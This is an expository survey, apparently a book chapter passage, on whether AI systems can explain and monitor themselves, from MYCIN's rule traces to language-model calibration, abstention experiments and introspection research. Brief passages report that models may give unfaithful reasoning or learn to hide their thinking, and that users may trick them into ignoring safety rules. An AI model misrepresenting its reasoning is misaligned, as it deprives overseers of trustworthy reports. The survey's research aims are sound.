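A more modest kind of self-explanation was already working in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules its developers have written with the help of specialists. In one rule, a round shape and a negative result on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory dye test, were strong evidence that an organism belonged to the genus *Neisseria*. This conclusion had a strength of 0.8, where 1 would mean certainty.

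MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could identify one, then checked whether their conditions were true. If a condition depended on another fact, finding that fact became a new goal. When no rule could supply a fact, MYCIN prompted the doctor for it.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types "WHY". MYCIN replies that it is trying to find out which category the organism belongs to. It lists the facts it has already established, which are that the organism is rod-shaped, has a negative Gram stain, and can live with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rule it is trying to apply, under which these facts are strong evidence for Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, if the patient did not catch the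 infection in hospital.

If the doctor types "WHY" again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity. Typing "HOW" moves down instead. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it names the rule that led to this conclusion. If the doctor asks how it got the result of the Gram stain, it answers that the doctor supplied the result in response to question 11.

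MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of the consultation, which Scott and colleagues call a history tree. For each goal, the tree showed which rules MYCIN had tried, which had succeeded, and why the others had failed. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led to it and reporting why they had failed.

The rules also had to be readable. The developers built all of them from 60 basic parts, each with a template for turning it into English. MYCIN could therefore explain a new rule made from the same parts without anyone writing new text for it.

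These explanations were faithful because MYCIN printed the same rule it had applied. It could not reach a conclusion by one rule and justify it by another that sounded better. But William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules rested on a deeper knowledge of disease that the program did not contain. For example, one rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that tetracycline can discolour growing teeth, but the rule mentioned only the child's age, so MYCIN could report that it had followed the rule but could not explain the reason for it.

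MYCIN also didn't use its explanations in its own reasoning; separate routines read the record to answer the doctor's questions. Other researchers built programs that used such records to change what they did. In 2005, Michael Cox reviewed this work alongside psychological research on metacognition in people. Programs had used traces of their own reasoning to choose new things to learn, avoid repeating work on familiar problems, escape from loops, and work out which step led to a good or bad result. For example, a delivery robot that arrives late might go back through its plan, find that it had assumed a door would be open, and stop making that assumption.

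Explicit records remained central to this approach. In *Computational Metacognition*, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) say its key characteristic is that the system represents traces of its own cognition in declarative form, as statements it can reason about, and then monitors them.

### Why a neural network can't replay its rules

Developers can easily save every activation that a neural language model computes while it answers a question, which gives them a far more complete record than MYCIN's. But the entries don't mean anything by themselves. MYCIN's history tree recorded that rule 37 had succeeded, and rule 37 was a statement about infections, whereas an entry in the language model's record would be a number such as 0.73, the value of one of several thousand activations at layer 40.

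Nobody wrote the calculations that produced this number. Training gradually adjusted the model's weights until it predicted text well, and nothing required the result to divide into steps that a person would recognise. The model has no basic parts for which someone could write English templates. A full replay of how the model rejected an application for a flat would be an accurate list of billions of multiplications, from which the applicant would learn nothing.

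A language model's written reasoning can include a step that had no effect on its answer or leave out the fact that decided it. This makes it different from MYCIN's history tree, which also listed steps leading to a conclusion but could include only rules that MYCIN had applied.

Returning to hand-written rules is unpromising. People can write down only the rules they think of, and everyday judgement seems to depend on too many rules to list. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, think that trying to specify them all would probably fail for the same reasons expert systems did. Language models can handle a much wider range of situations because they learn from examples, but this learning doesn't produce a list of rules that people can read. Researchers have responded to this problem in five main ways.

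### Self-monitoring as a component

One response is to build metacognitive monitoring into AI systems. Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, argue that AI systems have become smart without becoming wise, and that what they most lack is metacognition. Their example is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. Recognising that she is missing something and that someone else has it takes a different ability from knowing how to treat hearts.

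They say a machine could use this ability to seek out missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and reject results that make no sense. They expect such a machine to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating, and safer.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training will produce such a machine. Developers usually train a model by scoring its outputs, so a good output earns a good score even if the model reached it by a poor method. A model also produces text one token at a time, without feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones, and they are not surprised that such a system struggles to reflect on its own thoughts. They suggest adding components designed explicitly for this reflection. A checkpoint could pause the model when its confidence falls too low and make it try again or seek outside verification. A separate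 auditor could check its reasoning for contradictions. Labels on information could record how reliable its sources had been. They do not expect new components to be enough, so they also propose changes to training.

Other designs of this kind separate the monitoring from the thinking more completely. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), fast solvers attempt every problem using past experience. A metacognitive component then decides whether to accept their solution or start a slower solver that reasons step by step. Sethi and his colleagues Charles Courchaine, Hefei Qiu and Joshua Iacoboni have designed a monitoring layer that would direct a group of language models in a similar way.

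Such designs are attractive partly because they bring back something like MYCIN's record. If a component starts the slow solver because confidence has dropped below 60 percent, it can log the event, and the system can report it truthfully. But the log explains only why the system thought longer. If the solver is a language model that then diagnoses pneumonia, the log contains nothing about why it preferred pneumonia to bronchitis. The monitor also depends on the quality of its signals. Sethi writes in Live Science that his layer turns the language models' self-assessments into numbers, so it will work only if those assessments are reasonably accurate.

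Johnson and colleagues are less certain about explanation than about the other benefits, because psychologists disagree about how much people can observe of their own thinking. If people can observe the strategies that guide them, a machine with similar strategies could report them without extra work. Otherwise, a wise machine would have to construct a useful narrative about its own behaviour. The group would count this as explainability too, although a useful narrative may not be faithful to the process that produced the behaviour.

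### Self-explanation as a plausible story

A more sceptical view, based on how developers train models, is that a language model explaining itself produces the sort of explanation that people give in such situations. In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. It can learn to predict how a doctor would justify a diagnosis from how doctors talk about diagnoses, and learning how it would have made the diagnosis itself wouldn't improve the prediction. Later stages reward answers that people like or that turn out to be correct, but they don't directly reward a true account of how the model found those answers.

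The human explanations in the training text are also often wrong in the way Nisbett and Wilson described. A model that learned from shoppers' explanations would mention the quality of the stockings and leave out their position on the table. Its explanation would be even less accurate whenever its method differed from a person's, because it would describe a process it had never carried out.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, apply this scepticism to written reasoning. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a stationary sign. If the car's written reasoning then states that there are no obstacles ahead, engineers who trust it will look for the fault in the wrong place. They count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined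 to produce the decision, though it need not put every calculation into words. They think written reasoning often fails this standard, so nobody should treat it as an explanation without checking it by other means. They still recommend it for communicating with users and monitoring what models do.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a more limited claim. They argue that nobody has yet shown introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states and not merely be affected by them, but they do not argue that models are incapable of it. They illustrate the distinction with two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Language models always use their activations. For example, a model that labels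 a film review as negative relies on an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. It is unclear whether models also have anything like descriptions of their activations.

They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule might be right nearly every time, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would not monitor that state as such. Singh and colleagues conclude that accurate reports are not enough, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism that produces them.

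The argument from training is a good reason not to expect faithful explanations by default, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. Models often acquire abilities that nobody set out to teach them. For example, training that rewards correct answers might favour a model that can tell when it is confused. The standard set by Singh and colleagues is also very demanding. If Carruthers is right that people know their own decisions only by interpreting evidence about themselves, then people don't meet that standard for their decisions either.

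### Narrow access to internal states

Lindsey and others at Anthropic hold that models have some genuine access to their own states. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), which presents Lindsey's research to a general audience, stresses that this ability is highly unreliable and limited in scope. It accepts that models often make things up when they answer questions about themselves, but denies that they always do.

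Anthropic thinks the simplest explanation is a collection of narrow mechanisms rather than a general faculty for looking inward. Each mechanism does one job and may have developed for some other purpose. For example, a mechanism that detects unusual activity might have developed because it helps a model deal with inconsistencies in a text. The company compares this to feathers, which may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. This partly answers the argument from training, because a model could acquire a way of detecting its own states without being rewarded for describing them.

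Felix Binder and colleagues argued for a different kind of access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They examined whether a model can learn facts about its own behaviour that it could not have picked up from its training data. To do this, they tested whether it can predict its own behaviour more accurately than another model that has the same information about it. Singh and colleagues point out that a model might succeed by working out what its answer would be and then reporting some feature of that answer, much as a person might find out whether she knows a poem by starting to recite it. The model would then have knowledge that outsiders lack, but it wouldn't need any representation of its own states.

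People who take this view have practical reasons to care about weak and patchy access. Anthropic suggests that even unreliable introspection might help a model recognise that a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety rules. Anthropic also expects introspection to improve as models become more capable, and hopes that people will eventually be able to ask a model to explain its thinking and use the answer to find faults.

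That hope goes well beyond the claim about current models. A model with separate mechanisms for separate tasks might detect something unusual in its processing but still be unable to identify why it rejected an application.

### Truthful reporting as a trained skill

If models explain themselves poorly because nobody has trained them to do it well, developers could try training them. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Long and the AI researcher Ethan Perez proposed training a model on many questions about itself to which researchers already know the answers, then testing whether it also becomes more accurate on other kinds of questions. They hoped such training might eventually let researchers learn from models' own reports whether the models have morally important states, such as suffering.

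The difficulty is finding enough correct answers. People can't supply them by picking a model's most convincing explanations, because this would train the model to be convincing. One option Johnson and colleagues suggest, training models on how acceptable their explanations are, seems to have this problem. The training needs some independent way to find out what the model did.

Researchers can get such answers in several ways. They can run counterfactual tests and train the model to predict the results. They can also give a model a preference through fine-tuning, so that they know the right answer when they ask about it. Belinda Li and colleagues propose using measurements of a model's internals, such as what its activations represent or which words in a question affected its answer. They then train the model to describe these facts in ordinary language.

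Supporters of this approach need only assume that information about the cause of an answer is still available, through attention, when the model writes its explanation. They don't need to claim that current models can introspect, because training would teach the model to put that information into words, just as it teaches a model to translate or write code.

A model trained to explain its decisions might instead memorise its usual tendencies. For example, it could learn from repeated corrections that it tends to favour cheaper options, then mention price whenever someone asks about a choice. Its reports would usually be true, but they would be wrong whenever something else determined the choice. Singh and colleagues raise the related concern that fine-tuning may give a model a special mechanism for the trained task without revealing or creating any general ability. The case for training therefore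 depends on how well the model explains decisions unlike those in its training.

### Reading the internals

Interpretability researchers study what neural networks compute internally. Their work suggests that people could examine a model's activations instead of relying on its explanation. Psychologists mostly have to infer how a person thinks from her behaviour, whereas researchers who have a copy of a language model can observe everything it computes, change any part of the computation, and see what happens.

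This would avoid several problems with self-reports. A measurement of the activations doesn't depend on whether the model has access to its own states, has learned to talk about them, or is honest. Anthropic warns that a model with a good understanding of its own thinking might learn to misrepresent or hide it, and asking such a model more questions would be a poor way to find out. Barez and colleagues also point out that some unfaithful explanations are coherent. If a model uses a memorised shortcut but writes out a textbook method that leads to the same answer, researchers can detect the mismatch only by examining the model's internals.

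Researchers can also study a model's self-assessment through its activations. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to look for states related to the model's assessment of its situation, including effort and the audience it is addressing. Probes are simple classifiers that learn to recognise a state from the pattern of activations that accompanies it. That pattern may play no part in what the model does, so the next step is to use activation steering to check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

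In one respect this approach is the closest successor to MYCIN's method, since MYCIN's explanations also came from separate routines that read a record of what the program had done. But MYCIN's developers wrote its rules and already knew what they meant, while interpretability researchers have to work out what the patterns in a network mean and can get this wrong. They may also miss a cause because they didn't think to look for it.

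Access is another problem. An applicant refused a flat can't inspect the activations of a model that runs on a company's servers, and wouldn't understand them if she could. Someone has to analyse them for her and explain the result in words. She would then have to trust the analyst and the analyst's tools, which might be much better than trusting the model, but only if the tools work.

### Where the views conflict

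A researcher can hold several of these views without contradiction. Someone who thinks that models' explanations are mostly plausible stories has good reason to add a monitoring component, train models to explain themselves better, or read their internals. Training and interpretability support each other, because measurements of a model's internals can provide the correct answers for its training. Anthropic combines views by claiming that models have some access to their own states but insisting that people must validate what the models report.

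Some of the disagreement is also about words. Singh and colleagues reserve the term "introspection" for models that represent their own states, and acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define what they are studying by what models can do. Both sides could agree that a model contains a mechanism that detects unusual activity and still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

Other conflicts are real. If even a few of a model's reports depend on its internal states in the right way, they aren't all stories learned from human text. If ordinary training can produce useful self-monitoring, designers don't have to build it as a separate part. And if training can make a model's explanations reliable, people will have much less need to look inside it. These conflicts come down to six questions:

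- Do models already know when they are likely to be wrong and act on it, or do they need a separate component to do this for them?
- Does a model know anything about itself that an observer with the same information could not infer?
- Can a model notice a change in its own internal state, as opposed to merely being affected by it?
- Are the reasons a model gives for an answer the ones that produced it?
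- Does reading a model's internal activity explain its behaviour better than asking the model does?
- Can developers train models to explain themselves truthfully, even about decisions unlike those in their training?

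## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong, and act on it

A model that gives a nurse the wrong dose of a drug does less harm if it also advises her to check. To give such warnings reliably, it needs a signal that its answer may be wrong, and that signal has to change what it does. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found such signals in language models, but they have found less evidence that the signals govern what the models do.

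### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about drug doses, gives each answer 70 percent confidence, and gets seven right. Its calibration is perfect, but a nurse can't tell from its confidence which three answers are wrong. A second model gets the same seven right and gives those 90 percent confidence and the three wrong ones 60 percent. It is poorly calibrated, because none of its 60-percent answers were right, but a nurse who checks every answer below 90 percent will catch all three mistakes.

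Steyvers and Peters describe the usual measures of these two qualities. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The first model has an error of zero. The second has a gap of 10 points on seven answers and 60 points on three, so its error is 25 points. Discrimination is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first model has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second has a perfect AUC of 1. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had an AUC of 0.778 on a multiple-choice test and was overconfident.

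Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Anyone with a record of the second model's results can learn to read its "60 percent" as "probably wrong". This correction wouldn't help with the first model, because it gives every answer the same number.

AUC reflects both a model's self-knowledge and how good it is at the task. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cacioli in which a measure that corrects for task ability ranked a set of models in exactly the opposite order from AUC.

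### What models' confidence reveals

The starting point for this research is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. In one method, a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". The models predicted their own correctness better than chance, and larger models did better.

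Later results are more mixed. According to Liu and colleagues, models are often overconfident and, unlike people, have trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they did. One study, which used only tasks that involved manipulating digits, found that reasoning at length can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them.

Part of the problem with models' confidence ratings is how researchers ask for them. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative ratings.

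### Answering or passing

A model could state sensible confidence percentages without using them for anything. To find out whether it uses them, researchers borrowed a method from studies of animals, which can't put their confidence into words. They let the model decline questions and see which ones it declines. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) points out that a system can exercise control without monitoring by applying a blanket policy. A model that declines every question avoids all errors without knowing anything about itself, so researchers need to check whether it declines specifically the questions it would have got wrong.

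*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o first had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. These probabilities were far too extreme, but after a standard correction they were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.90. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to pass.

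GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would answer or pass in the second. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to pass, and it was equally likely to answer or pass at about 77 percent confidence. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor tested, including the question's difficulty and wording.

GPT-4o's decisions to answer or pass also depended only loosely on its confidence. It got 637 questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could pass, it passed on 566, answered 300 correctly and got 134 wrong. It therefore gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90, so answering only the 434 questions on which it had been most confident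 should have raised its accuracy much further. The instructions may partly explain the result, because they recommended caution and wrongly warned that some questions might have no correct option.

To test whether confidence affects whether a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. They added or subtracted an activation pattern for high confidence. Gemma declined to answer 66.5 percent of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0 percent at the strongest high-confidence setting.

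This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it passes, though perhaps not confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of passing, so the pattern may partly represent an inclination to pass. That would help explain why changing the pattern changes how often the model passes.

In the last part of the study, the researchers gave the models a threshold, such as 70 percent, and told them to pass whenever their confidence was lower. The models could do this, but Gemma needed the right wording. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma passed on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find the one they used. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had passed on only 4 percent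 of questions when it was free to choose.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a game in which a model could answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate. The model first saw how often the teammate had been right on other questions, and its goal was to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that knew which questions it was likely to get wrong would hand those over.

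Many models did this to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between answering a question correctly in an earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge. When he used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of its earlier correctness, the correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better. The newest in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

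Some models delegated too little or too much despite the signal. OpenAI's models usually handed over too few questions, and some models held back even when the teammate had been right every time. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. They behaved similarly when there was no teammate and they could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to explain the behavior.

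In the game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than either would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have alone. The models had some information about their own reliability but usually didn't use it well enough to benefit.

### The MIRROR benchmark

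*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether models use knowledge of their weaknesses when they carry out tasks. The benchmark first measures a model's performance in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and counts the areas where it scores below its own median as weak. It then gives the model two-part tasks in which each part requires a different skill. The model can do each part alone or get help from a tool or a person. The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of parts in weak areas that the model does alone and gets wrong.

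Wang tested sixteen models under four conditions.

| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about its weak areas | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| Separate software uses the scores to decide what the model may do alone | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no difference, but telling them what to do with the scores helped a little. Wang concludes that the models lack control rather than monitoring, and that designers should take the decision away from them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) also treats this as monitoring without control.

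The fall to 14.3 percent is less impressive than it looks, because tasks that the software hands over never count as confident failures. A system that handed over everything would score zero. The model would have got 38.7 percent of the handed-over tasks right. The success rate of the whole system, including the helper, is a fairer measure. With a helper that was right about half the time, that rate rose from 37.3 to 47.5 percent, a useful but much more modest improvement.

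The claim that monitoring was adequate is also doubtful. In another comparison, Wang handed over about 48 percent of the work, choosing the parts on which the models were least confident. This cut confident failures by about 50 percent, hardly more than handing over parts at random would have done. The confidence scores in that comparison therefore seem to have been a poor indicator of which answers were wrong, and a model can't act well on such a weak signal. The models also overestimated how well they would do on questions that combined two areas. Every model's average confidence was above 73 percent, but none got more than 54 percent right.

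The best-supported result is that giving a model accurate information about its weaknesses doesn't make it act on that information, at least when the information is just part of the prompt. But this comes from a single-author preprint whose only proprietary frontier model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it needs repeating on newer models.

### When more thinking is worth the cost

Passing is one way to respond to doubt. Another is to think for longer, which sometimes helps and always takes time and computing power. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard account around 1990, treating a further step of thinking as an action with benefits and costs:

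*value of computation = expected value of acting after more thought − expected value of acting now − cost of the thought*

The system should think further only if the result is above zero. More thought has value only if it might change what the system does, so even an excellent analysis is wasted if it is certain to confirm the first answer.

In an invented example, a medical system gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. It loses 1 point if it thinks further and 5 if it asks a doctor, who is right 98 percent of the time. If the system is 70 percent likely to be right, answering now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If further thought would raise that chance to 85 percent, thinking first is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 6 points. The value of computation is therefore 6 − 4 = 2 points, and the system should think. The table compares the question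 of whether to think further with two others.

| Chance of being right now | Chance after more thought | Answer now | Think, then answer | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | **9.0** | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 85% | 4.0 | **6.0** | 4.6 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0 | 0.0 | **4.6** |

In the last row the system is least confident, but thinking further gains nothing because it probably lacks a fact that it can't work out by thinking. To choose well, it has to predict both how likely it is to be right and how much that chance would rise with further thought. It also needs good calibration. If it believes its chance of being right is 95 percent when it is really 70, it will answer at once and lose an average of 2 points each time.

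The metacognitive component in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* decides whether to run the slow solver by weighing the expected reward against the resources the solver is likely to use. It estimates the reward from how well solvers did on the same task before. Making this estimate also takes resources, so the component uses approximations when a full analysis would take too many.

Language models do not seem to make such estimates well unaided. Liu and colleagues report that models have trouble dividing limited effort between problems, estimating the benefit of more effort, and deciding when to stop searching and move on. They also cite a method that detects signs of reflection in a model's written reasoning and stops the reasoning once it seems sufficient. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35 percent with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the models often reasoned for longer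 than was useful.

### Adding a monitoring layer

Sethi and his colleagues have designed a monitoring layer for groups of language models that would do this job. Sethi explains in Live Science that the layer tracks five numbers, which he calls a metacognitive state vector. They measure how emotionally charged the content is, how confident the model is in its answer, whether the situation resembles earlier ones, whether the information conflicts, and how much is at stake.

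Most questions would get a quick answer. If confidence fell too low or conflict rose too high, the layer would switch to slower processing and give the models different roles. For a patient whose symptoms point to two different diseases, for example, one model might act as an expert and propose a diagnosis while another acts as a critic and looks for symptoms the diagnosis doesn't explain.

Sethi reports no test results for the design and describes extensive testing as the next phase of the work. The idea is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that this particular layer improves answers. As he describes it, the trigger also depends on thresholds for confidence and conflict, not on a forecast of whether slower processing will help, so the system could do a lot of slow processing on questions like the one in the last row of the table.

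Other designs also depend on self-assessment. *Think²* (2026) uses the same base model to answer questions and to decide which ones need deliberate reasoning rather than a direct answer. If the model mistakes a hard question for an easy one, it may skip the reasoning that could have exposed the mistake. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (2025) partly addresses this by letting the system revise its assessment. The model rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 before trying to solve it. If the attempt then scores poorly on qualities such as coherence and consistency, the rating goes up and the next attempt gets more computation.

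MIRROR is stronger evidence for outside control than for these designs. Its software relied on measured scores from earlier tests rather than the model's assessment of its current answer. A hospital could similarly test a model on past cases and send the kinds of case it handles badly straight to a doctor. This would miss unusual errors in areas where the model is normally strong. A layer that monitors each answer might catch those errors if its signals were good enough.

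### How people read a model's confidence

Even a good signal of a model's confidence does little for users if it doesn't reach them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues gave people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and their judgements separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

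Longer explanations made people more confident in answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A nurse may therefore trust a dose more after reading three paragraphs in support of it than after reading one sentence, even though the dose is no more likely to be right. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise in a subject may be especially susceptible to this, because they are less able to judge how much someone else knows about it.

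Models also tend not to express doubt. Steyvers and Peters suggest this may come from training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. A model can therefore have a usable signal of doubt that never appears in its wording.

This part of the problem seems fixable. When Steyvers and his colleagues changed the explanations to express the models' internal confidence, people's judgements moved closer to that confidence and they got better at recognising wrong answers. But the researchers chose the wording to fit the probabilities, and models that choose their own wording do much worse. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which leading models mostly failed to express their uncertainty faithfully, though prompts that encourage metacognition and training that rewards accurate self-assessment both helped.

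### Confidence and the difficulty of the question

A sceptic can object that none of this requires a model to monitor itself. Questions about obscure people are hard for almost everyone, so a model could decline to answer them just by recognising that they look hard. Similarly, a teacher can read an exam paper and predict which questions a student is likely to get wrong without ever having met the student.

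Singh and colleagues found that in tests that ask models to classify their own internal states, the correct labels were largely predictable from the text the model had been given. When they broke the connection between the text and the labels, the models' performance fell to the baseline.

Ackerman tried to remove such clues by controlling for a question's subject, length, difficulty as rated by humans, and the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. A weak signal remained, but the clues often predicted the models' decisions at least as well. Some clues were misleading. Several models handed over more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. They seem to have relied on a general idea of which questions are hard rather than on how well they could answer them.

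The study of GPT-4o provides stronger evidence against the objection. Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by asking it 20 times with the answer options in different orders and recording how often GPT-4o was right. After they controlled for difficulty, the model's confidence on a single occasion still predicted whether it would pass on a question, while difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction. GPT-4o was therefore responding to more than the question's general difficulty.

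But the order of the options is also part of the text, so an outside program might be able to predict its effect. The stand-in for such a program used ten summary measures of each question's wording, and a better one might have predicted more. Steering shows that an internal state affects passing, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because that state could be an estimate of difficulty.

A more decisive test would use two models that are equally accurate overall but get different questions wrong. If the models skip questions because those questions look hard, they should mostly skip the same ones. If each model monitors itself, it should skip the questions it would get wrong and answer those that only the other model gets wrong.

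Researchers could also control what a model knows. They could invent a hundred people and fine-tune a model on the birthplaces of half and the occupations of the rest. They would then ask for both facts about everyone and allow the model to decline to answer. The names would all be familiar and the questions would look alike, so the model could not tell from the wording which facts it had learned. If it answered only the questions about facts it had been taught, its decisions would have to depend on its own knowledge. The experiment would also help test whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

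For many uses, an estimate of difficulty is good enough. A doctor deciding which answers to check can use a warning that usually appears beside the wrong ones, whatever produces it. But when the model fails at something that looks easy, nothing will prompt either the model or the doctor to check the answer.

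## Whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer could not infer

A model's report that it is bad at multiplying long numbers is probably correct. But anyone who has read about language models could have said the same, so the report isn't evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself. Nisbett and Wilson addressed this problem in people by comparing participants' reports with observers' guesses. Researchers now make the same comparison with language models, usually with a second model as the observer.

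A system has privileged access to one of its states if it can know about that state in a way that outsiders can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your expression, your words or a physiological measurement.

If a model has no privileged access to its own workings, asking it about itself has little advantage over asking another program to study it. A bank that wants to know whether its model favours younger applicants could learn just as much by showing the model's decisions to a second model.

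Whether a model has privileged access depends on what the observer knows. A language model's weights and the text it has received determine its activations, so an observer who has both could recompute them. No model has privileged access compared with that observer. A useful test needs an observer with less information, such as a person who sees the text but not the weights, or a different model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

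### What should count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. The definition doesn't require privileged access.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model said it had brainstormed, pictured a savanna, and read the poem aloud several times, though it can't read aloud. They concede that a charitable reader could match some of the other steps to something in the model, such as activations that represent elephants. But they think the model was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work, so they don't count its account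 as introspection.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and says that she has a fever. Her report is accurate and her fever caused it, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

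One proposed definition counts a process as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The report doesn't have to be perfect. A model would qualify if it could use little computation to report something that an outsider could discover only through an analysis of its activations that takes a lot of computation.

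Singh and colleagues say that privileged access is necessary but not enough. Labelling a film review depends on a model's internal states too, so they also require a second-order representation, which is a state that represents something about another of the model's states. A reflective program similarly has descriptions of the values in its memory.

An example from the philosopher William Ramsey helps explain what representing involves. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but calling the bend a representation of temperature adds nothing unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, something inside a model could change whenever its processing changes without representing that processing.

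The definitions give different verdicts on the same cases.

| Case | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies how human writers describe their work | No | No | No |
| The model infers a setting from text that anyone can read | Yes | No | No |
| The model accurately reports a state that outsiders could find only at greater cost | Yes | Yes | Only if it represents the state as its own |

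Privileged access matters most to someone who wants to use a model's reports, because it determines whether the reports add anything to what an observer could find out. A second-order representation matters more for deciding whether the model monitors its own thinking in anything like the way people are thought to.

### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

The second row of the table comes from a dispute about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 78, 20 and 2 percent, so the software picks the most likely token more often. At 2 they become 47, 33 and 19 percent, so unlikely tokens appear more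 often and the text becomes stranger.

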